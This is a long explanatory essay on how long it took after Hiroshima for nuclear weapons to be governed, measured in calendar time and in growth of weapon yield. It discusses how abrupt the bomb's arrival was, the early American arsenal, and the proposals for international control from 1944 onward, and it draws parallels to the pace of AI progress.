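# Governance lag after the arrival of nuclear weapons as a precedent for fast AI progress

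## What governance lag is and how the nuclear case measures it

Governance lag is the gap between the arrival of a dangerous capability and a rule or institution that limits its danger. Nuclear weapons are the standard historical example. The United States dropped the first atomic bomb used in war on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Seven years later it set off a hydrogen device several hundred times as powerful. The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing worldwide was signed on 5 August 1963, one day short of eighteen years after Hiroshima. It did not restrict building or possessing the weapons.

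People who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) often return to this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Its appeal is the argument that if governments needed eighteen years to agree on one modest limit for bombs, they have little hope of keeping up with something that changes faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

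That inference depends on a single number, which is less certain than it looks. The number changes greatly depending on which event one counts as the arrival of the danger and which as the first real limit. Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring the lag.

### The weapons and who had them

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei. In a big enough lump of material, the reaction multiplies and finishes in about a millionth of a second. The hard part is bringing the lump together quickly, because one that assembles slowly blows itself apart before much of it has split. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days later, used ordinary explosive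 to squeeze a ball of plutonium. *U.S. Nuclear Testing from Project Trinity to the Plowshare Program* records that it had the same design as the device American scientists had tested in New Mexico the month before.

The size of a fission bomb's explosion has a practical limit because the material must stay below the critical amount until the moment of firing, so a designer cannot simply add more. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and heat a separate store of forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse into heavier ones and release more energy. Fusion fuel does not go off by itself, however much of it is in one place, so a designer can make the explosion bigger by adding fuel or another stage, with no fixed limit.

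The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, which engineers express as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, while a heavy bomber of the time carried several tons of conventional explosive.

A bomb's yield matters less without a way to get the bomb to its target. In 1945, a propeller-driven aircraft had to carry it for hours from an island base. By the 1960s, ballistic missiles could travel between continents in about half an hour, and submarines carried other missiles out of sight. In 1970, the United States began to deploy MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. Changes like these affected how fast a war could start and whose weapons would survive its first hour, even when yields stayed the same.

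For four years, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, Britain in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964 (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all the warheads, so almost any useful limit needed the consent of both. They first negotiated at the United Nations, where "international control" meant that states would place atomic energy under an international authority.

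### Cultural lag, the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that rules lag behind technology predates nuclear weapons. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called it "cultural lag". He distinguished the material side of a culture, such as its houses and factories, from the laws, customs and beliefs by which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that in modern times the material side usually changes first, and that people live by arrangements that no longer fit until the adjustment comes.

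One of Ogburn's cases was American forestry. Felling trees as fast as possible suited a small population surrounded by woods. In his view, the country should have switched to large-scale conservation by about 1875. It did so only in the first years of the twentieth century, and he put the lag at a quarter of a century or more. He admitted that both dates were hard to fix. The first was especially difficult because it rested on an opinion about when Americans ought to have changed their ways. Critics therefore called the concept of cultural lag subjective. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, it survived this criticism for decades, then declined, and briefly revived when atomic power arrived.

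Governance lag is a narrower concept that covers only dangerous capabilities and ends with a rule or an institution, so it excludes changes in family life or religion. Its start and end can both be dated events, which makes the measurement less subjective, though someone still has to choose the events.

Few of Ogburn's reasons for delay involve speed, so a slow technology would have met the same obstacles. Most American state legislatures of his day met only every two years. The people who needed a change were often not the people who had to make it. Workers were the ones hurt in industrial accidents, for example, but a legislature representing everyone had to pass the compensation laws.

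Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for governance lag, with an emphasis on speed. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially for decades while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. One of its examples is a clean-air statute in which the US Congress tied deadlines to a particular ozone standard but also ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard, so the law went out of date as the agency made the required revisions.

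The pacing problem is the claim that technology moves faster than governance, so the gap between them widens. Governance lag is a length of time. It can be long even when the technology stands still, and short for a fast-moving technology if people prepare the rule in advance.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objected that the image of a race turns "law" and "technology" into two objects, each at some measurable stage of progress, when the trouble usually consists of particular legal problems. She sorted these problems into four kinds: a new activity may need a special law to restrict or encourage it, lawyers may be unsure how an old rule applies to it, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or an old rule may have lost its reason for existing. For nuclear weapons in 1945, the first kind far outweighed the others. Jurists did argue over whether the existing laws of war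 covered atomic bombing, but the main problem was the lack of a new rule, so it is at least sensible to ask when the world got one.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a tension between two requirements, knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it, that tend not to coincide.

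Collingridge's dilemma explains why control fails, not how long the failure lasts. Writers often conflate it with the pacing problem; *The Moral Check* (2026), for instance, treats the lag of oversight behind AI as an embodiment of the dilemma. The nuclear case shows the difference. On 7 August 1945 anyone with a newspaper could learn what the new weapon did to a city, and the bomb industry was still small and almost entirely inside one country. By Collingridge's logic, control should have been easy at that point, because the danger was known while the technology was young. Agreement still took eighteen years. Few people outside the laboratories had thought about radioactive fallout from multi-megaton tests, or about hydrogen bombs on missiles, but ignorance of the basic danger cannot account for much of the delay.

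Governance can lag without causing disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that pollution regulation has typically come late and then caught up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts this as success only if the delay brings no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Nuclear weapons fall far short of that condition. Each year of delay in regulating exhaust fumes leads to more deaths, but the losses stop growing once the rule takes effect. Delay in controlling nuclear arms might do no harm at all, or it might leave time for a war whose damage no later rule could repair.

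### Which events start and stop the clock

Measuring governance lag requires a rule for when it ends, and Liu (2026) offers a usable one. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which is about robots, defines the lag as the delay and "capability mismatch" between a measurable change in robot deployment and an institutional response able to address its consequences. The response must be substantive, meaning that it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory review, activates a funded program or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag.

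Liu also breaks the lag into parts: how long it takes to see the change, how long institutions take to respond once they have seen it, and how long support takes to reach the people affected. The atomic bomb was seen almost immediately, so the first part was close to zero. Nearly everything that follows is about how long institutions took to respond.

Below are the main dates, counted from the bombing of Hiroshima. Laws and treaties are dated by signature (for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the day it opened for signature), and the International Atomic Energy Agency is dated from when its statute took effect.

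| Event | What it was | Date | Months after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | American plan for international control, presented at the United Nations | 14 June 1946 | 10 |
| US Atomic Energy Act | Law placing American atomic energy under a civilian commission | 1 August 1946 | 12 |
| First hydrogen device | American test in the Pacific, code-named Mike | 1 November 1952 | 87 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work | 29 July 1957 | 144 |
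| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Ban on tests in the air, under water and in space | 5 August 1963 | 216 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Pledge by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them | 1 July 1968 | 275 |
| SALT I | US-Soviet freeze on missile launchers and limit on missile defenses | 26 May 1972 | 322 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | First treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles | 8 December 1987 | 508 |

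The first row measures proposal lag, the time until a government formally puts forward a serious plan for control. It is ten months if the Baruch Plan is the stopping event. The fifth row measures agreement lag, the time until rival powers accept a binding limit. With the Partial Test Ban Treaty as the stopping event, it is 216 months (eighteen years), more than twenty times as long. For over seventeen of those eighteen years, at least one government had already proposed a plan.

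The proposal lag may have been shorter than ten months. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a State Department plan that American diplomats showed to the Soviet side in Moscow in December 1945, and counting that plan as the first proposal would cut the lag to four months. The physicist Niels Bohr had made the case for international control in a memorandum to President Roosevelt in July 1944, a year before the first bomb existed. A private memorandum does not count as a government's proposal, but it makes it harder to argue that nobody had thought of the problem in time.

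Studies of AI law have begun to make a similar distinction. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses the term "proposal-enactment gap" for the delay between proposing a measure and enacting it, and notes for comparison that fewer than 100 days separated the launches of OpenAI's models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The resemblance to proposal and agreement lag is limited, because a legislature can outvote a bill's opponents, while limits on the Soviet or American arsenal needed the consent of the country that held it.

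The second row of the table shows that difference. By Liu's test, the lag would end after one year with the Atomic Energy Act, because the Act created enforceable obligations for everyone in the country who handled fissionable material or atomic secrets. But the Act bound only Americans, and it did not limit the number or size of the bombs their government could build. It limited some dangers, such as a private trade in plutonium, but did not reduce the danger of nuclear war.

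Later stopping events raise the same issue. The Antarctic Treaty of 1 December 1959 was a binding limit signed by both superpowers, and counting it would shorten the agreement lag to a little over fourteen years. But it banned nuclear explosions on a continent where nobody was carrying any out, so few people would feel that it had brought the bomb under control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty restricted something the powers were actually doing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (1994) describes it as effectively ending tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space. However, it limited only testing, not the weapons themselves. The lag from Hiroshima is nearly 27 years if the stopping event must cap the superpowers' own missiles, as SALT I did, and more than 42 years if elimination is required.

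A treaty can also take effect long after it is signed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect twenty months later, in March 1970.

The start date is no more certain. Several of the works in Hatz's review date the lag from the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, because physicists then understood that a bomb might be possible. That start date makes the lag to the Partial Test Ban Treaty more than 24 years. One could also reasonably start with the Soviet test of August 1949, because agreement lag concerns rivals and only one country had nuclear weapons until then. The lag is then just under 14 years. If the capability in question is a weapon that can destroy a very large city in one explosion, it arrived in November 1952, and the lag is ten years and nine months.

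So the same history yields a lag of less than 11 years (hydrogen device to test ban) or 49 years (discovery of fission to the first elimination of missiles), and both figures are correct. Hiroshima is still the best default starting point because the danger became public that day. Using it also avoids the flaw in Ogburn's forestry example, which required a judgment about when governments should have noticed the problem. But the statement "governance took eighteen years" is complete only if it names the start and end events.

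### Measuring the lag by growth in the weapon

All the figures so far are calendar lags, which measure governance lag in months or years. Capability lag measures the same interval by how much the capability grew before the limit took effect. After a ten-year delay, rule-makers face roughly the same problem if the technology has hardly changed, but if its power has doubled every year, they face something about a thousand times as powerful. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the limit takes effect after *L* months, the capability has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*.

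Yield is the obvious measure for nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. The Mike device of November 1952 released 10.4 megatons (10,400 kilotons), the highest yield for that year's Pacific series in the *List of United States nuclear weapons tests*. Mike's yield was about 690 times Hiroshima's, which is 9.4 doublings. Over 87 months, that is one doubling about every nine months.

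The doubling time does not depend much on the exact yield of the first bombs. Atomic Archive's *United States' Nuclear Tests* lists the two dropped on Japan at 18 and 21 kilotons. Starting from 18 kilotons increases the doubling time from 9.2 months to 9.5.

The figure of one doubling every nine months is an average over uneven growth. The largest American test of 1948 reached 49 kilotons, so yields doubled only about every 19 months in the first 33 months after Hiroshima. Over the next 54 months they rose by a factor of more than 200, doubling every seven months. Much of that increase came from the change from pure fission to thermonuclear designs. The 1952 series that included Mike also included a 500-kiloton pure fission bomb, and Mike was about twenty times as powerful. The United States exploded the two within about two weeks of each other, and the difference between them accounts for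 more than four of the 9.4 doublings.

On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over the Arctic, some 3,300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest yield had doubled every 17 months on average since August 1945, with 11.7 doublings in 195 months, but only every four years since Mike, growing less than fivefold in nine years. No larger bomb has been exploded since. Had the pace from Hiroshima to Mike continued until the test ban of August 1963, the largest bomb would have yielded around 175,000 megatons, 3,500 times the actual maximum.

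Measured by yield, the capability lag up to the Partial Test Ban Treaty is a factor of about 3,300. The United States had already reached a thousandfold increase by March 1954, when it exploded a 15-megaton bomb. The record yield did not rise in the 24 years between the 1963 and 1987 treaties, so the capability lag by this measure is the same for both. But the arsenals kept changing during those years, so yield was no longer the right measure.

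Part of the reason is geometrical. The distance at which a blast wave has a given strength grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area it flattens grows with the two-thirds power. Mike's yield was 690 times Hiroshima's, which means about 9 times the radius and 78 times the area. The area therefore doubled about every 14 months, while the yield doubled every nine. The same rule makes very large bombs wasteful. Ten one-megaton bombs can flatten about twice as much ground as one ten-megaton bomb, and in ten different places. Once most cities could be destroyed by a single warhead, military planners had much more use for additional warheads than for bigger ones.

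The number of bombs kept rising even after growth in yield had become very slow. Zaidi and Dafoe give fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. That is an increase of at least 500-fold in about twelve years, or a doubling every 16 months or faster.

The yield figures also leave out accuracy, which matters most against some targets. To destroy a missile in a concrete silo, a warhead has to land close enough for the blast to crush the silo. By the cube-root rule, halving the distance by which it misses helps as much as making it eight times as powerful. A smaller, more accurate warhead could therefore threaten targets that the 50-megaton bomb, dropped from a slow aircraft, could not.

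Yield is a misleading record of progress because it ignores delivery. By yield, the hydrogen bomb arrived in November 1952 with Mike, but Mike was a refrigerated installation the size of a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. A hydrogen bomb that one country could drop on another came later. Yield also doesn't show that missiles cut flight time from hours to half an hour. Analysts of the arms race partly got around these problems with a measure called equivalent megatons, which raises each warhead's yield to the two-thirds power and adds up the results for a whole arsenal. This measure accounts for the number of warheads and the area they could destroy, but not for accuracy or flight time, where much of the progress after 1961 took place.

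## How abrupt the arrival of nuclear weapons was

Hiroshima is a natural starting point for measuring the governance lag partly because nuclear weapons seem to have appeared all at once. That impression mixes up three kinds of abruptness. In 1945 the bomb was a technical jump, a far better explosive than anything before it. It was also a surprise to the public and most officials, who had given it no thought. The strategic jump, which suddenly made the bomb's owner much stronger than every other country, took several more years.

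### Energy per kilogram and energy per dollar

*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, at their previous rate of improvement, explosives would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the power per kilogram of the Nagasaki bomb. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological change, compared explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, which is the mass of TNT that makes the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. The group fitted an exponential trend to chemical explosives, from gunpowder around the year 800 to hexanitrobenzene in the early 1940s, and extended it to the level of the Nagasaki bomb.

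Gunpowder has a factor of about 0.5 and hexanitrobenzene about 1.8, so explosives improved roughly 3.6-fold in some 1,140 years, or one doubling every 620 years. The Nagasaki bomb, including its casing, has a factor of about 4,500. That is about 2,500 times better than hexanitrobenzene, or a little over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 7,000 years at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts still got a jump of more than 3,000 years when it used a straight line, or an exponential that leaves out the early gunpowder figure. A bigger reservation is that the 7,000-year figure partly reflects how slowly chemical explosives had improved since the Middle Ages. At that rate, even a tenfold gain would have counted as 2,000 years of progress.

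Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, attributes the jump in explosive power to the move from chemical to nuclear reactions. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while fission releases it from inside the nucleus, where the forces are much stronger. There is no energy source between the two, so inventors could not have moved from one to the other in small steps. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that plutonium has about three million times the explosive energy of the same weight of TNT.

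Grace disagrees with a common alternative explanation, that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a lump of uranium becomes explosive all at once when it reaches critical mass. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in December 1938, less than seven years before the first test. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, with no threshold, explosives would have gained about a thousand years of progress each year. The threshold can only have compressed a few years of improvement into a single moment.

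Energy per kilogram matters for carrying a bomb, but as Grace pointed out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, whoever pays for it may care more about energy per dollar, which did not jump. AI Impacts put the cost of building one more bomb in 1946 at $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 dollars. At 20 kilotons, that is about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. In the same dollars, TNT cost a little over $10,000 a ton, and ammonium nitrate, which bomb-makers mixed with it, cost about $5,600 for the same energy. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime program over the nine bombs built by the summer of 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton.

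These numbers are rough, and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak. The $25 million comes from an anecdote about an admiral who asked the pilot of the Nagasaki plane, just before take-off, if he knew what his bomb had cost. The TNT price dates from around 1920 and covers only the explosive, without a casing or fuse. Ord calculates $97 million in wartime dollars for each uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type, or about six times as much per ton as the anecdote implies. The early bomb may have been somewhat cheaper or much more expensive per ton than TNT, but nothing suggests a leap in value for money. That leap came later, and AI Impacts estimates about $400 per ton for a batch of American warheads planned in 2013.

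In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why the price of nuclear weapons could be ordinary even though their physics was not. Engineers cannot make a nuclear bomb cheaper by making it weaker or less reliable, because of how chain reactions work. So while early versions of most inventions are worse than their rivals in several ways, an early nuclear bomb could be worse mainly by being expensive.

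### The American arsenal from 1945 to 1950

A government with a revolutionary explosive still needs enough bombs, and aircraft to carry them. The table compares the official American stockpile totals, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, with the higher totals in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, which were compiled for a reference work.

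| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Combined yield in kilotons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

The historian David Alan Rosenberg also put the American arsenal at 9, 13 and 50 bombs for 1946, 1947 and 1948, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a history of the postwar weapons program. By either count, the arsenal was tiny for three years and then grew very quickly. Even in 1950, all the American bombs together had less explosive energy than the single hydrogen device tested in November 1952.

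Counts of early American bombs differ partly because it was unclear what qualified as a bomb. Rosenberg found that in mid-1947 the United States had 13 nuclear cores but 29 of the mechanical assemblies, with casings and conventional explosives, that went around them. Correll (2015), in *Air Force Magazine*, notes that as late as 1947 the country had no bomb assembled and ready for use. In January 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, visited the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He came away believing that it had one or two working bombs, and called the day one of the "saddest days of my life".

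The shortage of bombs was partly a choice. Ord reports that the next plutonium bomb would have been ready about ten days after Nagasaki, and another bomb ten days after that. Estimates made shortly after the war put capacity at 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year, but the United States built only seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947. Meade (2018), in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, writes that when the war ended the country had the unassembled parts of one bomb and no concrete plans to make more. Scientists were leaving Los Alamos as fast as they could, and the reactors that made plutonium were deteriorating. In October 1945 a board under General Carl Spaatz advised that the bomb did not justify any significant change in the size or organization of the air force. The number of bombs rose quickly only after tests in the spring of 1948 showed that designers could get bigger explosions from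 less material.

Delivering the bombs was just as difficult. Each weighed more than four tons, and only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry one. According to *Fission before Fusion*, there were 46 of these aircraft at the end of the war and 23 in working order at the end of 1946. When the stockpile reached about 50 bombs, the air force had about 35 suitable aircraft and 20 trained crews, and assembling even 20 bombs would have taken about a month. The first intercontinental bomber, the B-36, arrived in 1948 but was not in full service until 1951.

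One early bomb could do little that a large air force could not already do. Ord puts the deaths from the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 at 100,000 in a single day. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people at once and 140,000 by the end of the year. By the cube-root rule for blast, a bomb equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT flattens about as much ground as 740 one-ton bombs, which 100 to 200 B-29s could have carried. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* equates the Hiroshima bomb with thousands of B-29s carrying ordinary bombs, but it compares only energy.

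Christiano makes the same comparison in money. He uses an estimate that firebombing cost about $10,000 for each person killed. If the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan each killed 100,000 people, firebombing would have cost $2 billion to kill as many, close to the $1.83 billion that Ord gives for the whole American program. Christiano tentatively converted the $10,000 from £5,000. At the wartime exchange rate it would be $20,000, which would make the atomic bombs cheaper than firebombing. He estimates that by 1950 they were cheaper by a factor of ten.

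The atomic bomb immediately reduced the number of bombers that had to reach a city to destroy it in one raid, from hundreds to one. This would matter a great deal once there were hundreds of bombs, but in 1946 the United States had enough to destroy perhaps nine cities, if the bombers reached them.

### Whether a four-year lead could have been decisive

Christiano's more ambitious claim is about what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. He estimates that a country needed about four years to build nuclear weapons and another four for them to far surpass conventional explosives. The world economy, by comparison, took about twenty years to double. He guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive and a two-year lead would not. He knows of no other technology in which such a short lead would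 be enough.

However, the United States did not dominate the Soviet Union during its four-year lead. Several people who replied to Christiano argued that it could not have, because its bombers were slow and increasingly vulnerable to jet fighters, and it had too few bombs to cripple an industrial country. Casualty figures give this argument some support. Thirteen bombs, each killing as many people as died at once in Hiroshima, would have killed about 900,000. The Soviet Union kept fighting in the Second World War despite conventional area bombing that, by Ord's figure, killed 500,000 of its civilians.

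But that objection is based on the arsenal the United States actually had, which was small because the government let production slump. A country that meant to exploit its lead would have kept its scientists, run its reactors hard and trained more than twenty crews. It might also have achieved its aims without destroying Soviet industry. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, though the Soviet declaration of war in the same week makes it hard to know how much the bombs contributed. Some people at the time thought the United States could use its advantage, and the mathematician John von Neumann argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb of its own.

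One could also accept that four years would have been enough to decide the war but argue that nuclear weapons were not special. On this view, four years' progress in fighter aircraft, tanks or codebreaking, handed to one side in 1941, would also have decided the war, so Christiano's four years are evidence about how fast all military technology was moving. This argument is partly persuasive, but its examples are untested, and a better tank does not let a country destroy its rival's capital in one flight.

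A lead is also hard to exploit if nobody knows how long it will last. Correll reports that the US Navy expected a Soviet bomb in 1965, the Army in 1960 and the Air Force by 1952. If the American government trusted the Navy's or the Army's forecast, it had no reason to hurry.

The bomb most plausibly gave the United States the beginnings of a decisive advantage, which would have taken several years of determined production to make real. It changed the strategic situation faster than most weapons do, but not suddenly.

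### The path from 1933 to 1945

The physicists who worked on fission had years of warning. According to Ord, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, though he did not yet know of any element that would sustain it. He saw that it might make a bomb possible and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The element turned out to be uranium, whose nuclei Otto Hahn split in Berlin in December 1938. After the news spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Joliot-Curie's team published the crucial measurements in the spring of 1939, and on 29 April *The New York Times* ran an article about possible huge fission explosions.

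It was still unclear whether anyone could build a practical bomb. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a bomb would need 13 to 44 tons of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, cut this to "a pound or two". The true amount was larger, but their memorandum persuaded the British government to investigate. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee predicted a bomb equal to 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about four times as powerful, so people with access to the committee's report had a fair idea of the danger four years in advance. The report was much less accurate about cost, as the American plants for uranium bombs cost more than forty times its estimate.

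Ord divides the work of building a bomb into prerequisites, some of which had alternatives. Every country needed the basic ideas, a major political commitment and a working design, but the design could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium took enormous factories, but the bomb itself was then fairly simple. Plutonium was cheaper to produce, because chemists could separate it from the uranium in a reactor, but it would work only in an implosion bomb, which was extremely hard to design. The United States pursued both designs, which were ready within three days of each other.

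Small mistakes held other countries back for years. German scientists mismeasured the properties of graphite and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They turned to heavy water, which came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet scientists considered only reactors with uranium spread evenly throughout, a layout that does not work with natural uranium, until they learned of the mistake from spies in 1943.

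For three years, the American effort lacked political commitment more than anything else. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, but Roosevelt took more than two months to see the man who brought the letter, according to a Department of Energy history. He then gave the work to a committee whose head filed the MAUD report away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States in 1941 to find out why nobody had answered. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then lobbied for a serious effort, which began in September 1942 under General Leslie Groves.

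The effort to build the bomb started late. The program had cost only $15 million by the autumn of 1942, but it cost more than a hundred times as much over the next three years. It employed 125,000 people at its peak and about 500,000 in total. Most of the money went to factories, and only 4% went to Los Alamos. The total cost equaled nine days of American war spending. It took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a usable bomb, and nearly half of that time was spent in a slow committee. The bomb might have arrived sooner with better management, or much later without the war.

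### Secrecy and the surprise of August 1945

The warning reached very few people. After 1940 American physicists stopped publishing important results on fission, and most of the half a million people who worked on the bomb did not know what they were making. Harry Truman, as vice president, knew almost nothing about the project until he became president in April 1945. Roosevelt had given nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told the scientists not to discuss it. Some scientists made plans for postwar control anyway, but public debate was impossible because the weapon was secret.

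Some of the secrecy ended quickly. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained how to separate uranium and make plutonium but left out implosion. The size of the arsenal stayed hidden for much longer. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only a few officials knew. Decades later, Norris, Cochran and Arkin estimated the 1950 stockpile at 700, more than twice the figure the government later released.

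Soviet leaders were better informed than most of the US Congress. A spy in London sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw it. By early 1942 Soviet intelligence knew that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet program one to two years. Stalin did learn from Hiroshima that a bomb definitely worked, and the Soviet program expanded at once.

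Surprise can explain only part of the governance lag. Secrecy is relevant to proposal lag because it delayed public discussion and left officials to draft plans in a hurry, but the first American plans still came within months. Agreement lag is harder to attribute to surprise because it depended on the Soviet government, which had been following work on the bomb for four years before Hiroshima.

The technical jump explains even less of the delay. Because of it, nobody could have foreseen the bomb by studying the progress of TNT, but that no longer mattered once newspapers had reported the bombing of Hiroshima.

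The strategic change most directly affects agreement lag, because rivals bargain over the forces they have and expect to have. This change left governments more time than the word "abrupt" suggests. When the United States presented the Baruch Plan, it had about nine bombs, and the first Soviet test was more than three years away.

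## Early proposals for international control, 1944 to 1949

The physicists who foresaw the bomb also produced the first ideas for controlling it, more than a year before Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe list seven influential proposals from between July 1944 and June 1946, six written for Western governments and one written by the Soviet government. None had led to an agreement by the end of 1949.

### Warnings before Hiroshima

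The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British scientists working on the American bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on control while the three countries were still allies. In a letter to Churchill that May, Bohr (1944) pointed out that physicists all over the world already knew the principles behind the bomb. He later explained in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Atomic Archive) that he had hoped early consultation would build the confidence the allies needed to cooperate on other matters. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to the uranium mines and plants.

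Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. On 19 September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short secret agreement, which Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) reproduces. In it they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Few officials saw the agreement. After Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask London for one.

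Eleven days after the two leaders signed, Stimson's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, gave him advice much like Bohr's. They expected other countries to catch up with the United States within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information, keeping only military and manufacturing details secret, and sending inspectors from an international organization.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a fuller case on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) considered how the United States might stay safe without an agreement. They argued that secrecy would fail because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the Earth's land, was bound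 to have some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack, and might tempt a weaker rival to strike first. The only other protection they could think of was to break up America's big cities and scatter the people and factories across the country.

The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, so the report's forecast was much more accurate than those of the US Army and Navy.

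The Franck Report's best-known recommendation was to show the bomb to representatives of the allied nations in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it on Japan. The report argued that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. If international agreement seemed hopeless, the report advised the United States to delay even a demonstration, because every month in which other governments doubted that the bomb worked would extend the American lead.

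The Franck Report suggested two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could extract much bomb material, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, the board could let countries produce as much as they liked and track every pound of uranium, which would require more trust.

The government's atomic advisers discussed the demonstration and rejected it. On 21 June, Stimson's committee on the bomb confirmed that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. The physicists advising the committee could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither group seriously considered the recommendations on international control.

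### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

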